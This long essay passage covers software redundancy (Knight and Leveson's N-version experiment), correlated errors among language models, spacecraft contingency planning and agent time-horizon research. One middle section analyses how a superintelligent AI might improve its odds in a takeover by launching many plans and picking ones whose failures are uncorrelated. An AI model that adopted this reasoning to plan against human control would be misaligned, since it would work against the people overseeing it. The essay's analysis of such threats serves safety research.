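An obvious remedy is to have a different team write the program for each unit. In N-version programming, the teams work separately from one specification, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. This works well if different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

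Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th, thoroughly tested program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in the million cases. If failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same case is

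P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does, both calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, this predicts 127 coincident failures in a million cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. On two of the cases, eight programs failed together.

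To check whether chance could explain the excess, they calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of coincident failures and n the number of cases. The statistic measures how many standard deviations separate the count from the prediction. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence, and they got 100.5.

The shared mistakes tended to come from parts of the problem that were hard for everyone. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, forming an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities.

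Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six programs in six languages rarely had identical faults.

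In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the Los Angeles specification dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later examined 20 programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The programmers had followed a method close to the one the critics favored, and the team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson were therefore right on the narrow statistical question, although all these experiments used students rather than professionals.

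Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson reported a failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, about 17 times lower. Their data imply that the rate would have been over 600 times lower if the failures had been independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. A million cases produced 429 coincident failures, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than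 half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which any two good ones can outvote. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

Reliability engineers often describe such cases with a simple formula. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt fails, *k* the number of attempts, and *b* the fraction of failures whose cause would defeat every attempt. The chance that they all fail is then about

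P(all fail) ≈ bq + ((1 − b)q)ᵏ

Here *bq* is the chance that a shared cause defeats all the attempts, and the rest is the chance that separate causes do. If each of three attempts fails 10% of the time and a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, all three fail about 1.1% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail 0.1% of the time.

| Attempts, each 90% reliable | All fail, nothing shared | 1% of failures shared | 10% shared |
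|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | under 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Extra attempts soon stop helping, because they can't reduce *bq*. This weakens the best mathematical argument for the planner's side, that a much longer plan needs only a few more tries per step. With independent failures, a hundred-step plan that allows three tries at each step succeeds 90% of the time. If a tenth of the failures at each step have a shared cause, it succeeds only 34% of the time, and extra tries can't raise that above 37%.

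### A hundred first tries

In an online discussion about whether a superintelligence would make mistakes, one commenter argued that it might not need a reliable plan. Some routes to catastrophe might be no harder than a problem a human could solve given a thousand years to think and then a hundred simultaneous "first tries", only one of which has to succeed. The argument is strong if the tries are independent, because a hundred plans that each have a 5% chance of working give a 99.4% chance that at least one works.

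Suppose instead that all hundred plans depend on one belief about how some institution works, and the belief is as likely to be false as true. Each plan works 10% of the time if the belief is true and never if it is false. Each plan still has a 5% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is now just under 50%, because all of the AI's plans fail if the belief is false.

Launching the plans together also prevents the actor from learning from early failures. An actor who tried them one at a time, and could survive the failures, would begin to doubt the belief. By Bayes' rule, 22 failures in a row would lower the belief's probability from 50% to about 9%, leaving 78 tries for plans that don't depend on it.

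The commenter specified "various candidate plans", not a hundred copies of one plan, but the argument still assumes that plans devised by a single mind can differ enough in how they fail. Nobody can measure this for a superintelligence, though researchers have measured how far today's language models share their errors.

### Errors that AI models share

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities that people can't easily look up. Each model answered every question hundreds of times. Most of a model's error on a question was common to all its answers, so averaging them removed very little of it. If ρ is the common share of the variation in errors, *N* answers are worth

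N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the typical model ρ was about 0.91, so thirty answers were worth 1.1, and even a million would be worth no more. Thirty answers from different models would be worth about 1.65. When copies of a model discussed their answers for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the common error remained.

Larger models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had made them. This may partly be because the questions that good models still get wrong have unusually tempting wrong answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*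 (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

These measurements matter most to someone who averages answers or takes a vote. The commenter's AI needs only one success in a hundred, and by that standard groups of models do much better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed together on only 160 of more than 12,000 questions. Multiple-choice tests can make a group look better than it is, though, because with so many models, one may guess correctly. Models also share more failures on harder problems. On *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of 32 difficult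 medical cases, all seven leading systems failed the same 11.

### Choosing plans that fail differently

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent those failures. A superior planner could likewise list each plan's assumptions and choose plans that share few of them, rather than leave the variety of its plans to chance.

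Plans that rely on opposite assumptions can work even better than independent plans. If a belief is as likely to be true as false, the planner can prepare one plan that works only if it is true and another that works only if it is false. Each plan has a 50% chance, but one of them always succeeds. Two independent plans with the same chances would both fail a quarter of the time. Separate plans also avoid one difficulty with Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to build a single device that suits ten different guesses. Some guesses may demand incompatible designs, and separate plans can accommodate each of them.

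Variety can be worth some loss of quality. If three plans each fail 20% of the time but share no causes of failure, all three will fail together 0.8% of the time. That rises to 1.1% for plans that each fail only 10% of the time but share a tenth of their failures. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a group of models averaging 72% accuracy answers a question correctly, while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its members make the same error.

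To choose plans this way, the AI has to know which of its errors occur together. Outward differences are a poor guide. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two models from different families made more similar errors than two from the same family. Similarity in writing was a better guide in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Tieman and Markou used a file-compression program to measure how many patterns two models' writing had in common, then compared the models' wrong answers on unrelated tests. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least similar writing still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but their excess agreement was about half that of the most similar pairs. An AI could use such methods to find some of its shared errors.

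A superintelligence would also have to notice mistakes in its own reasoning. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave models problems set in worlds with different laws of physics and then had them assess their own work. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained an earlier error, the model's assessment stated that there was none. The sample is small, and a superintelligence might be far better at this.

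Testing directly whether backups fail independently takes an enormous number of trials when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that such testing is infeasible for software on which lives depend. Two independent backups that each fail once in 10,000 uses will fail together once in 100 million uses on average. Confirming with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than that takes about 300 million trials without a joint failure. A takeover planner might accept a 1% risk that all its plans fail. Confirming that level of risk would take only about 300 trials, but the planner would have to find 300 situations enough like the real one.

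Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. The companies and agencies behind Ariane 5 had agreed to leave its flight path out of the guidance units' specification, so checking the units against that document could not have revealed the problem. Simulations of the whole flight used software stand-ins for the real units. The Board concluded that feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data to a real unit on the ground would have exposed the fault. After the crash, engineers ran the units' software with data from the actual flight, and it failed in the same way.

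## Spacecraft that had to work the first time

Engineers can seldom repair a space probe after launch, so they do much of their thinking beforehand. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as practical evidence that thought can replace experiments. Software engineers release imperfect programs and fix them later, because changes are easy to make. Probe engineers take far longer to get everything right. They also fit general-purpose equipment that they can control from Earth, so that people can run experiments they think of years later without launching another spacecraft. The example therefore includes preparing to change the plan as well as getting it right.

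### A clock with a switchable correction

Yudkowsky and Soares use the first GPS satellites as an example of preparing for two theories at once. They write that the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't. Engineers did something slightly different on NTS-2, a GPS test satellite that carried the first caesium atomic clocks into orbit in June 1977. According to relativity, a clock in that orbit runs faster than one on the ground, because weaker gravity speeds it up more than its motion slows it down. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* says that people on the project were unsure how large the correction should be, or even in which direction, and some doubted that it was needed. The engineers therefore built in a frequency synthesizer, which controllers could switch on after launch to shift the clock's output if the clock ran as relativity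 predicted.

They let the clock run uncorrected for about three weeks. In *Initial Results of the NAVSTAR GPS NTS 2 Satellite* (1978), Easton, Buisson and McCaskill compared the results with the prediction:

predicted: 445.0 parts in 10¹², or about 38 millionths of a second gained per day

measured: 443.1 parts in 10¹²

GPS receivers work out distances from the travel time of radio signals, so a timing error of 38 millionths of a second is equivalent to about 11.5 km. The measurement was within half a per cent of the prediction. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* gives slightly different figures, 442.5 measured and 446.5 predicted, but a clock unaffected by relativity would have shown no shift, so either pair confirms the effect. On 3 August, controllers switched the correction on.

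This was a contingent plan with two branches, one for each theory, and the engineers chose between them by testing the theories in orbit. NTS-2 is therefore a good example of planning for uncertainty, but it does not show that planning can replace experiments.

Even the planned corrections needed checking. In October, controllers made a finer adjustment that should have slowed the clock by 7.8 parts in 10¹³ but slowed it by 14.5, so the clock went from running very slightly fast to very slightly slow. Easton and colleagues knew this only because they measured the clock's rate again.

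Once the theory was settled, GPS engineers could use a fixed plan for the predictable part of the problem. They now adjust caesium clocks on the ground before launch. They generally don't adjust rubidium clocks this way, because their rates can jump unpredictably during launch. Instead, they measure those clocks in orbit and have the satellites broadcast corrections. The ground adjustment was slightly wrong at first because somebody had left a term out of the calculation. GPS managers knew this by the early 1980s, but eight years passed before the specifications changed, presumably because the broadcast corrections were good enough that the change wasn't urgent.

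### Mars Polar Lander

NTS-2's controllers could watch a clock for weeks, but a Mars landing takes only minutes. Malin Space Science Systems wrote in *Mars Polar Lander Descent Imaging* that descent cameras "have to work the first time." The lander's parachute, legs and engines did too. On 3 December 1999, Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth as planned, and NASA never regained contact.

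The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), written at the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, concluded that the engines had probably shut down too early. The Board's chairman, Casani (2000), explained how in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that detected contact with the ground, so that the computer could turn off the engines. The legs swung out while the lander was still on its parachute, which could trigger a sensor. The software accepted any signal that lasted two readings in a row. It should have ignored signals from before it started checking for touchdown, at a height of 40 metres, but it kept the earlier signal in memory.

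At 40 metres, then, the software would have found a stored touchdown signal and shut down the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second, and without thrust it would have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

where 3.7 is the acceleration due to gravity on Mars, in metres per second squared. The intended landing speed was 2.4. The fall would have taken a little over two seconds. The software had just used its estimate of the lander's height to start the check, so it had the information needed to reject the signal, but nobody had given it a rule for comparing the two.

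Casani acknowledged that no flight data confirm this account, because the lander didn't transmit during its descent. But ground tests strongly support it. Spaceflight Now, a news site, reported that the sensors tripped in four of five leg tests on a similar lander that NASA was preparing for 2001.

Lockheed Martin, which built Mars Polar Lander, ran a full-scale test of the lander's legs before launch. Thomas Young, who led a separate review of NASA's Mars programme, said that the sensors were wired incorrectly and produced no signals. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that none of the test plans called for checking whether the software could withstand brief false signals.

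According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, the engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals when the lander's legs opened, and they required the software to ignore those signals. But the written requirement didn't describe them, and the programmers didn't handle them properly. After NASA lost the lander's sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, more than 50 senior experts listed ways the landing could fail. The list included a premature touchdown signal, but the experts were satisfied with Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing. A planner can therefore foresee a failure, write a rule for it, and still lose the mission because the rule doesn't work.

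The plan did provide for losing Mars Climate Orbiter, which was supposed to relay the lander's data. The lander could also transmit directly to Earth or through an older orbiter. Two small probes that travelled with the lander were also never heard from. They were identical, like the guidance units on Ariane 5, so they could have shared a fault, but the JPL Special Review Board couldn't determine why they failed.

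To save money, the project had spent nothing on equipment that didn't directly help the lander reach the ground safely, including a radio link during the descent. The Board considered this reasonable for a single mission but a mistake for a series, because the crash left no clues for the teams building the next landers. In a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler observes that a space agency can attempt another Mars landing if it accepts a few years' delay and spends hundreds of millions of dollars. NASA did so, later rebuilding the lander meant for 2001 as Phoenix, which landed safely in 2008.

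### Curiosity and the landing record

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on 6 August 2012 without help from Earth. Its radio signals took almost 14 minutes to arrive and its descent took about seven, so when controllers learned that it had entered the atmosphere, it had already been on the ground for several minutes.

Engineers had fixed the order of events in advance. A heat shield slowed the capsule, a parachute slowed it further, and then a rocket-powered platform lowered the rover to the ground on cables. The engineers left much of the timing and all of the fine steering to rules that used onboard measurements. The capsule steered itself through the upper atmosphere by rolling to change the direction of its lift. The parachute opened when the capsule had slowed to a chosen speed, and the platform adjusted its engines using radar readings of height and speed.

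Curiosity's method of detecting touchdown also avoided a weakness in Mars Polar Lander's, in which a brief false signal from a leg sensor could register as a landing. As Curiosity's wheels took the rover's weight, the platform above it needed less thrust to stay up. The computer cut the cables only after the thrust had settled at the lower level.

Curiosity's computer chose among actions that people had prepared, much as a thermostat does, and did not replan. If the only parachute had torn, the computer would have had no other way to slow the capsule enough. Curiosity shows that a contingent plan can do a lot when its designers understand the task and the sensors work.

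NASA has tried to land ten full-size spacecraft on Mars, from Viking 1 in 1976 to Perseverance in 2021, and lost only Mars Polar Lander. Other space agencies have had one clear success in seven attempts, China's Zhurong rover in 2021. NASA's record is impressive given that each spacecraft had a single chance to land, but nine successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Later missions also drew on the results of earlier ones. NASA's parachutes are based on Viking's, and Perseverance reused most of Curiosity's landing system.

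Several of the failures came from bad measurements. In 2016, the European lander Schiaparelli swung so fast under its parachute that one of its motion sensors stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. As a result, the computer calculated that the lander was already below ground level. It released the parachute, fired the engines for three seconds and shut them down while the lander was still more than 3 km up. Three companies tried to land on the Moon in 2025, and two had trouble measuring height. Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright in March. A few days later, Intuitive Machines' Athena ended up on its side after its laser altimeters gave poor readings. In June, ispace's Resilience crashed because its laser rangefinder took too long to produce valid readings. The actions in a contingent plan depend on sensor readings, so the plan needs a way to recognise false ones.

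### Galileo's jammed antenna

NASA's Galileo probe suffered a failure that its designers had not planned for. It left Earth in October 1989 with its main antenna folded like an umbrella. *Galileo's Rocky Road to Jupiter* (Nilsen and Jansma, 2013) reports that controllers told the antenna to open on 11 April 1991 and waited twenty minutes for a signal that it had fully opened, but never received one.

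NASA's *Galileo Jupiter Arrival Press Kit* (1995) says that a few of the antenna's 18 ribs had probably stuck. The pins that held them had lost their lubricant, apparently from vibration while trucks carried the antenna back and forth across the United States. JPL's 1991 press release *Galileo Antenna Deployment Problem Under Analysis* mentions that the antenna had redundant motors. A spare motor would have helped if the first had burned out, but it could not free stuck ribs.

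Controllers turned the probe towards the Sun and away again, hoping that the metal would expand and shrink enough to free the pins. They switched the motors on and off more than 13,000 times and spun the spacecraft as fast as it could go. Meanwhile, a separate team worked out how to run the mission without the antenna. It soon rejected launching a relay satellite, which would have cost too much and taken too long, and concentrated on a small antenna that Galileo had been using near Earth.

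This antenna spread its signal so widely that the probe could send only about 10 bits per second from Jupiter. The engineers couldn't increase the probe's transmitting power, so they combined the signals from several large dishes on Earth and installed better receivers. They also wrote new software for the probe that compressed its data, shrinking some images to as little as one eightieth of their original size. *Optimizing the Galileo space communication link* (1994) adds that they used stronger error-correcting codes and reprocessed recorded signals to recover data that the receivers had missed.

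Nilsen and Jansma give the resulting data rates. The times in the last column are based on the planned rate, at which Galileo could have sent about one picture a minute.

| Link from Jupiter | Bits per second | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Main antenna, as planned | 134,400 | 1 minute |
| Small antenna, no changes | 10 | 9 days |
| With better reception on Earth | about 300 | 7.5 hours |
| With compression and better coding as well | equivalent to about 4,500 | 30 minutes |

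Galileo's final data rate was only about 3% of the original, but shortly before the spacecraft reached Jupiter, NASA expected to achieve at least 70% of the mission's scientific goals. The team kept the most important observations, including all the data from a small probe that Galileo dropped into Jupiter's atmosphere, and planned for about 1,500 images. It gave up on filming the planet's weather, which would have taken tens of thousands of images.

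Choosing which data to keep took a great deal of planning. *Galileo mission planning for Low Gain Antenna based operations* describes how the team divided transmission time and tape recorder space among eleven instruments and other users, orbit by orbit. They had to do this before knowing how well the improved ground stations would perform or how much the data would compress. Replanning is also planning, so a superior planner would presumably be better at it too.

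The new plan made Galileo depend on its only tape recorder. Most of the spacecraft's electronics came in pairs, but the designers had expected to need the recorder only during a few busy periods. Now almost every image would have to wait on the tape until the small antenna could send it. In October 1995, two months before arrival, the recorder failed to stop rewinding and seemed broken. Some engineers investigated while others began redesigning the software to work without it. After two weeks they found that the tape had only stuck. They wound extra tape over the damaged part and left it there, and cancelled pictures of the moons Io and Europa to keep the recorder free for the atmospheric probe's data. Galileo survived the loss of its antenna by using up its spare equipment, which left less to fall back on when something else went wrong.

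### Preparing for failures nobody has listed

Some of the equipment that saved Galileo was there for other reasons. While Galileo was grounded after the Challenger disaster, engineers worried that its memory chips might fail, so they doubled the memory. They did this for reasons unrelated to the antenna, but the extra memory later held data waiting for transmission. Controllers could also reprogram the computers. After Galileo reached Jupiter, they replaced all of its flight software, which Nilsen and Jansma say nobody had done before on a deep-space mission.

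A planner can therefore make some provision for a failure without knowing what it will be, by including spare capacity and a way to change the plan. This supports the case for planning, because such provision is itself a kind of foresight. But spare equipment adds weight and expense to a spacecraft, and Mars Polar Lander had little room for either. NASA had asked for it at about half the cost of an earlier Mars lander, and according to the Board it had too little allowance for added weight at so early a stage of its design.

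A team also needs time to use spare capacity. Nilsen and Jansma call time the Galileo team's most significant resource, since the team had about four years between the antenna's failure and the probe's arrival at Jupiter. Mars Polar Lander had about two seconds between the probable shutdown of its engines and the crash. Extra memory would not have helped, and a radio command from Earth would have arrived many minutes too late, so only a rule already in the software could have saved it. Galileo is also one of the most famous rescues in spaceflight, so it is better evidence of how people can recover from an unforeseen failure than of how often they do.

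A better planner might have had more chance of preventing Mars Polar Lander's failure than Galileo's. Everything needed to find Mars Polar Lander's fault was available before launch, because the engineers knew about the false signals and the mistake was in the code. A superintelligence that checked the code against the sensors' behaviour would probably have found it. Galileo's antenna was missing lubricant on a few metal pins that nobody had examined. A superintelligence might have suspected that the truck journeys could damage the antenna, but it would still have needed someone to inspect the pins.

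The engineers also had the advantage of facing no opponent. The physics of landing on Mars doesn't change in response to a plan, so engineers can expect a correction to keep working. Mars Polar Lander's software would accept any touchdown signal that lasted for two readings, and an opponent who discovered that rule could have sent a false signal. Galileo's engineers spent four years on their recovery, which would have given an opponent time to stop it.

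## AI agents on long tasks: planning, execution and recovery in 2025 and 2026

AI agents fail far more often than spacecraft, and researchers can run the same agent on the same task many times. An agent here is a language model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Since 2025, several groups have measured how agents' chances of success fall as tasks get longer, and others have tried to work out why. Agents that finish long tasks might plan better than those that don't, recover better from mistakes, or make fewer mistakes in the first place.

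### Giving the model the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested language models on a task that required no planning and supplied all the information they needed. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

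The first experiment gave seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models one word per turn and required them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. For a model that got each turn right 99% of the time, independently, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and because the task required no extra knowledge or planning, the difference came from their greater ability to carry out instructions.

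Because the chances of success at each step multiply, small improvements of this kind matter more in long tasks. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that length to 693 steps. Progress that looks slow on short tests can therefore produce large gains on long tasks, even if the model's planning doesn't improve.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could add up no more than six. "Thinking" models, trained to reason at length before answering, did far better.

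| Model | Words added in one turn | Implied errors per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every word, and it counts only errors that remain in the final answer. A thinking model can correct a slip in its working before giving a total, so these figures don't show how much of GPT-5's lead came from making fewer slips and how much from correcting them.

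### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the version with many turns, the models' error rate rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues thought the models might have had trouble with the growing length of the conversation, or their own earlier mistakes might have led them to make more. To test this, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns at a chosen rate and measured each model's accuracy at turn 100.

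Both explanations were right for the smaller models. Even when the record contained no errors, these models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record had no errors, but they too got worse as the number of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

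Self-conditioning can't cause a model's first mistake, because the record contains no earlier mistakes. If a single mistake ruins the task, self-conditioning therefore doesn't affect the outcome. It is mainly an obstacle to recovery, because it matters when the agent can still complete the task after a mistake but has to work well from then on.

Thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking ordinary models to write out their working did not remove it. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Companies train thinking models by rewarding success, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. These models also don't receive their working from earlier turns, so they may approach each turn afresh.

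However, a model can be unaffected by its earlier mistakes without correcting them. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. They acknowledge that their stricter measure for whole tasks gives no credit for correction either, because it counts any mistake as a failure.

The closest test of recovery was an instruction to check the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context windows, and their accuracy collapsed sooner than it would have without the checks. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among many answers from one model also helped only slightly, as expected if the answers share errors. Showing a model only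 the most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only in tasks like this one, where the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

Agents on more realistic tasks have similar trouble. Sinha and colleagues searched another group's annotated records of failed runs for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They found this in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% on GAIA (questions for general assistants). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of succeeding. In other cases, the agent detected that something had gone wrong but misidentified the cause, so its new plan addressed a problem it didn't have. The researchers made these judgments by hand. Because the records included only failures,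 the percentages don't show how often agents recover.

### Ord's half-life

For evidence about longer and more varied work, researchers mostly rely on METR, which measures what AI agents can do. METR estimates how long a task takes a skilled person, often by timing people, and then has agents attempt it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should complete about half the tasks that take a person an hour. The time horizon is not how long the agent can work alone, and an agent that solves a task is usually much faster than a person (METR, 2026).

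Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of how success falls with length. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of success then falls in the same way as the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

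Here *t* is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The formula also fixes the 80% horizon:

T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent METR had tested at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were.

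Ord tentatively concluded that the fit suggested agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", because one would expect a constant failure rate if a task had many parts and failing at any of them ruined the whole. People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting failed parts. A less interesting explanation, he noted, was that METR's graph combined people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones keep going, so the group's success rate falls more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts, even if each person's failure rate is constant.

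### Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons

Ord's formula was much less accurate for a later model. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, only 9% of the 50% horizon. The agent was better at long tasks than expected, less reliable on short ones, or both.

It may be that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for machines whose failure rate changes with age. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula:

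P(success) = (1/2)^((t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls during the task, so an agent that gets through the early stages is less likely to fail later. The ratio of the two horizons is 0.32 raised to the power 1/*k*.

| | *k* | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant rate | 1 | 0.32 |
| Leading AI models in Hamilton's fit | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.15 to 0.28 |
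| Value that would explain Opus 4.5's ratio | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| People in Hamilton's fit | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model and lower still for humans, and took this as a sign that people correct their errors better. More capable models failed less often overall, but their *k* was no lower than that of weaker models. On this reading, agents had improved by making fewer mistakes at every stage, but the way they recover had not become more like that of people.

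Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the result had persuaded him he was wrong about the constant rate. He had expected Opus 4.5 to have a human-like *k*, which would have explained the gap between its horizons. But Hamilton's fit gave it about the same *k* as other AI models, and Ord said he was puzzled.

A failure rate that falls during a task might be a sign of recovery, but METR's curve doesn't show such a fall, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same pattern on their own. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 20 hours on the rest, and its failure rate stays constant throughout each task. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon will be about 5 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon about 28 minutes, which are nearly the figures for Opus 4.5. This happens because the agent often fails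 hard tasks even when they are short and often completes easy ones even when they are long.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If METR's type of curve gives an 80% horizon that is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, it could have come from a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates, or from tasks in which the failure rate rises as the agent goes on. The ratio of 0.09 is therefore compatible with agents that recover well, don't recover at all, or get worse after a mistake.

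Tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated this variation and calculated two 80% horizons for what was probably Opus 4.5: about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes for tasks chosen at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that in a similar statistical model, recent agents' 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's figures, rather than much shorter. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in METR's estimates of human working time for differences in difficulty.

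METR's method of fitting the curve can also widen the gap. The curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit short and long tasks separately, so METR warns that doing better on hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. For example, on METR's type of curve, an agent with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 50% horizon of two hours would complete 11% of 16-hour tasks. If it then improved only on long tasks and completed 33% of the 16-hour ones, a flatter curve that fits this improvement would have a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The agent's 80% horizon would fall by 10% even though it was no worse at short tasks, because its success rate on half-hour tasks would be 79% on the new curve, down from 80%.

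According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, and luck or overfitting on a few of the longest tasks may have raised Opus 4.5's result. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

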